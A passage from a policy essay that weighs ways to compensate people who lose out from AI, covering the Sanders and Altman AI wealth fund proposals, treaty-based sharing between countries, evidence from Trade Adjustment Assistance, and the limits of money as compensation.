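The usual model for a public AI fund is Alaska's, which has saved part of the state's oil revenue since 1976 and holds $91 billion. It has paid residents a dividend since 1982, but Fortune (2026) reports that the dividend fell from over $3,200 in 2022 to $1,200 in 2026, and that the fund also helps pay for the state budget. Its record suggests that a fund can last through many changes of government, though its payments are less dependable.

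In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would make the largest American AI companies pay a one-time 50 percent tax in shares. His office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* estimates that an annual dividend of 5 percent would give every American more than $1,000. Over ten years, that would cover a little over half of the $18,000 that the translator with no shares loses in the earlier example. If she lost her job and took one that paid $20,000 a year less, the dividend would replace a twentieth of the lost pay.

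Equal dividends compensate poorly because most of the money goes to people who haven't lost anything. If all 100 people shared the owners' levy of 15, each would get 1.5, and the workers would still be worse off with fast AI.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested a much smaller fund, to which each leading American developer would give 5 percent of its shares. Quartz (2026) reports that it was unclear whether the other companies would agree, and that the plan might need an act of Congress. Assuming the same companies and valuations as in Sanders's bill, the fund would pay each American about $100 a year.

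Prospect objects that a government with hundreds of billions of dollars in AI shares would be reluctant to regulate the companies. It cites Norway, which still licenses oil and gas projects despite its environmental commitments. Sanders expects the opposite, because a public commission would hold voting shares, giving the public "the ability to slow" AI down. The fund would make the conflict over safety worse if its managers considered only dividends, but if they also considered danger, they would favour fast AI only when it was worth the risk to citizens.

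These plans don't yet bind anyone. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposes ideas including a public wealth fund, but calls them "intentionally early and exploratory". Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* supports insurance for people who have to take lower-paid work and, if many jobs disappear for good, long-term income support that taxes on AI companies could finance. An AI wealth fund was still only a proposal when Cameron's *Silicon Valley Socialism* (2026) criticised the idea in October.

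### Sharing the benefits between countries

A dividend paid to Americans would not compensate the call centre worker in Manila. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews proposals to share AI resources and technology with countries that sign a safety treaty, which would give countries without leading developers a reason to join. Leading countries might agree because sharing could give their companies more of the world market. Under a related proposal, signatories would restrict trade in AI products with countries that didn't enforce the rules.

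A treaty can make such promises more credible by spreading the exchange over time. If the leader provides computing power every year in which the follower admits inspectors, either side can stop when the other does. This works only while both sides still have something to withhold, so a leader that gained a decisive advantage could stop sharing.

Governments have not gone nearly this far. The New Delhi declaration was voluntary, and the fund Guterres requested there would amount to less than 50 cents for each person in low- and middle-income countries.

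### What happened to workers who lost from trade

The United States has long compensated some people who lose from policies that benefit the country as a whole. In 1962 Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance for workers who lost their jobs because of imports. The programme's benefits include training, income support, and allowances for job searches and relocation, according to Mathematica, which helped to evaluate it. The Heritage Foundation's *Trade Adjustment Assistance*, which argued for abolishing the programme, says that before 2009 workers in full-time training could receive cash payments for up to 104 weeks.

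The official evaluation, *Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program* (Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues, 2012), found that after four years participants were earning about $3,000 a year less than other unemployed workers. The Century Foundation, which supports the programme, points out that some participants had spent up to two of those years in training. People who chose to take part may also have had worse prospects to begin with.

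*Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained* (Hyman 2018) uses a better comparison. Officials investigated whether imports had caused each group of layoffs, and some investigators approved more cases than others. Cases were assigned almost at random, so Hyman could compare similar workers whose cases went to lenient or strict investigators. Workers who received help earned about $50,000 more over ten years, although their yearly advantage had disappeared by the end of that period.

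Hyman's result is the more convincing of the two, but it shows only that displaced workers did better with help than without it, not that the help made up for losing the original job. For a translator whose pay fell from $60,000 to $40,000 a year, an extra $50,000 would cover a quarter of the $200,000 she would lose over ten years.

Deciding who qualified was hard when imports caused the job losses, and it would be harder for graduates whom AI had kept from being hired. The programme also illustrates the commitment problem. Congress let it lapse in 2022, and it stopped accepting new workers even though the imports continued.

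### What money cannot repair

After human extinction, nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation. People could be paid in advance for accepting the risk, as workers in dangerous jobs are, but the cost would be enormous. At Jones's value of $250,000 for a year of life, an American with 40 years left would need about $100,000 to accept one extra percentage point of risk. Paying that to 340 million people would take $34 trillion, almost five times the value of Sanders's fund. Compensating patients who would die during a pause is similarly difficult. A payment could help a patient enjoy his remaining years or provide for his family, but if he would give everything he owns to live longer, no sum would fully compensate him for dying sooner.

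Money is also a poor substitute for political influence, because people need influence to make sure the money keeps coming. *How to Count AIs* (2026) replies that humans will still be able to vote and to regulate AI, for example by banning it from critical sectors. That is true as long as governments obey the results of votes. Amodei warns that an army of autonomous drones might follow unlawful orders that human soldiers would refuse, and a dividend would not protect citizens from a government with such an army.

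Some workers would lose more than income. Most respondents to Jacobs's survey valued something about their jobs more than the pay, and Amodei thinks people's need for meaning and purpose is ultimately more important than their need for money. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest paying people for useful activities that have no market, such as community service. A translator could also live on her dividend and go on translating. She might enjoy it as much as before, or she might find that she had valued having readers who needed her.

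People who are not yet born can't agree to a payment, but a fund could save money for them. The Future of Life Institute describes one that would entitle everyone born on Earth to a share. This would help whoever is alive in 2300, if civilisation and the fund both survive. It could not compensate people whom the decision about AI prevents from ever existing.
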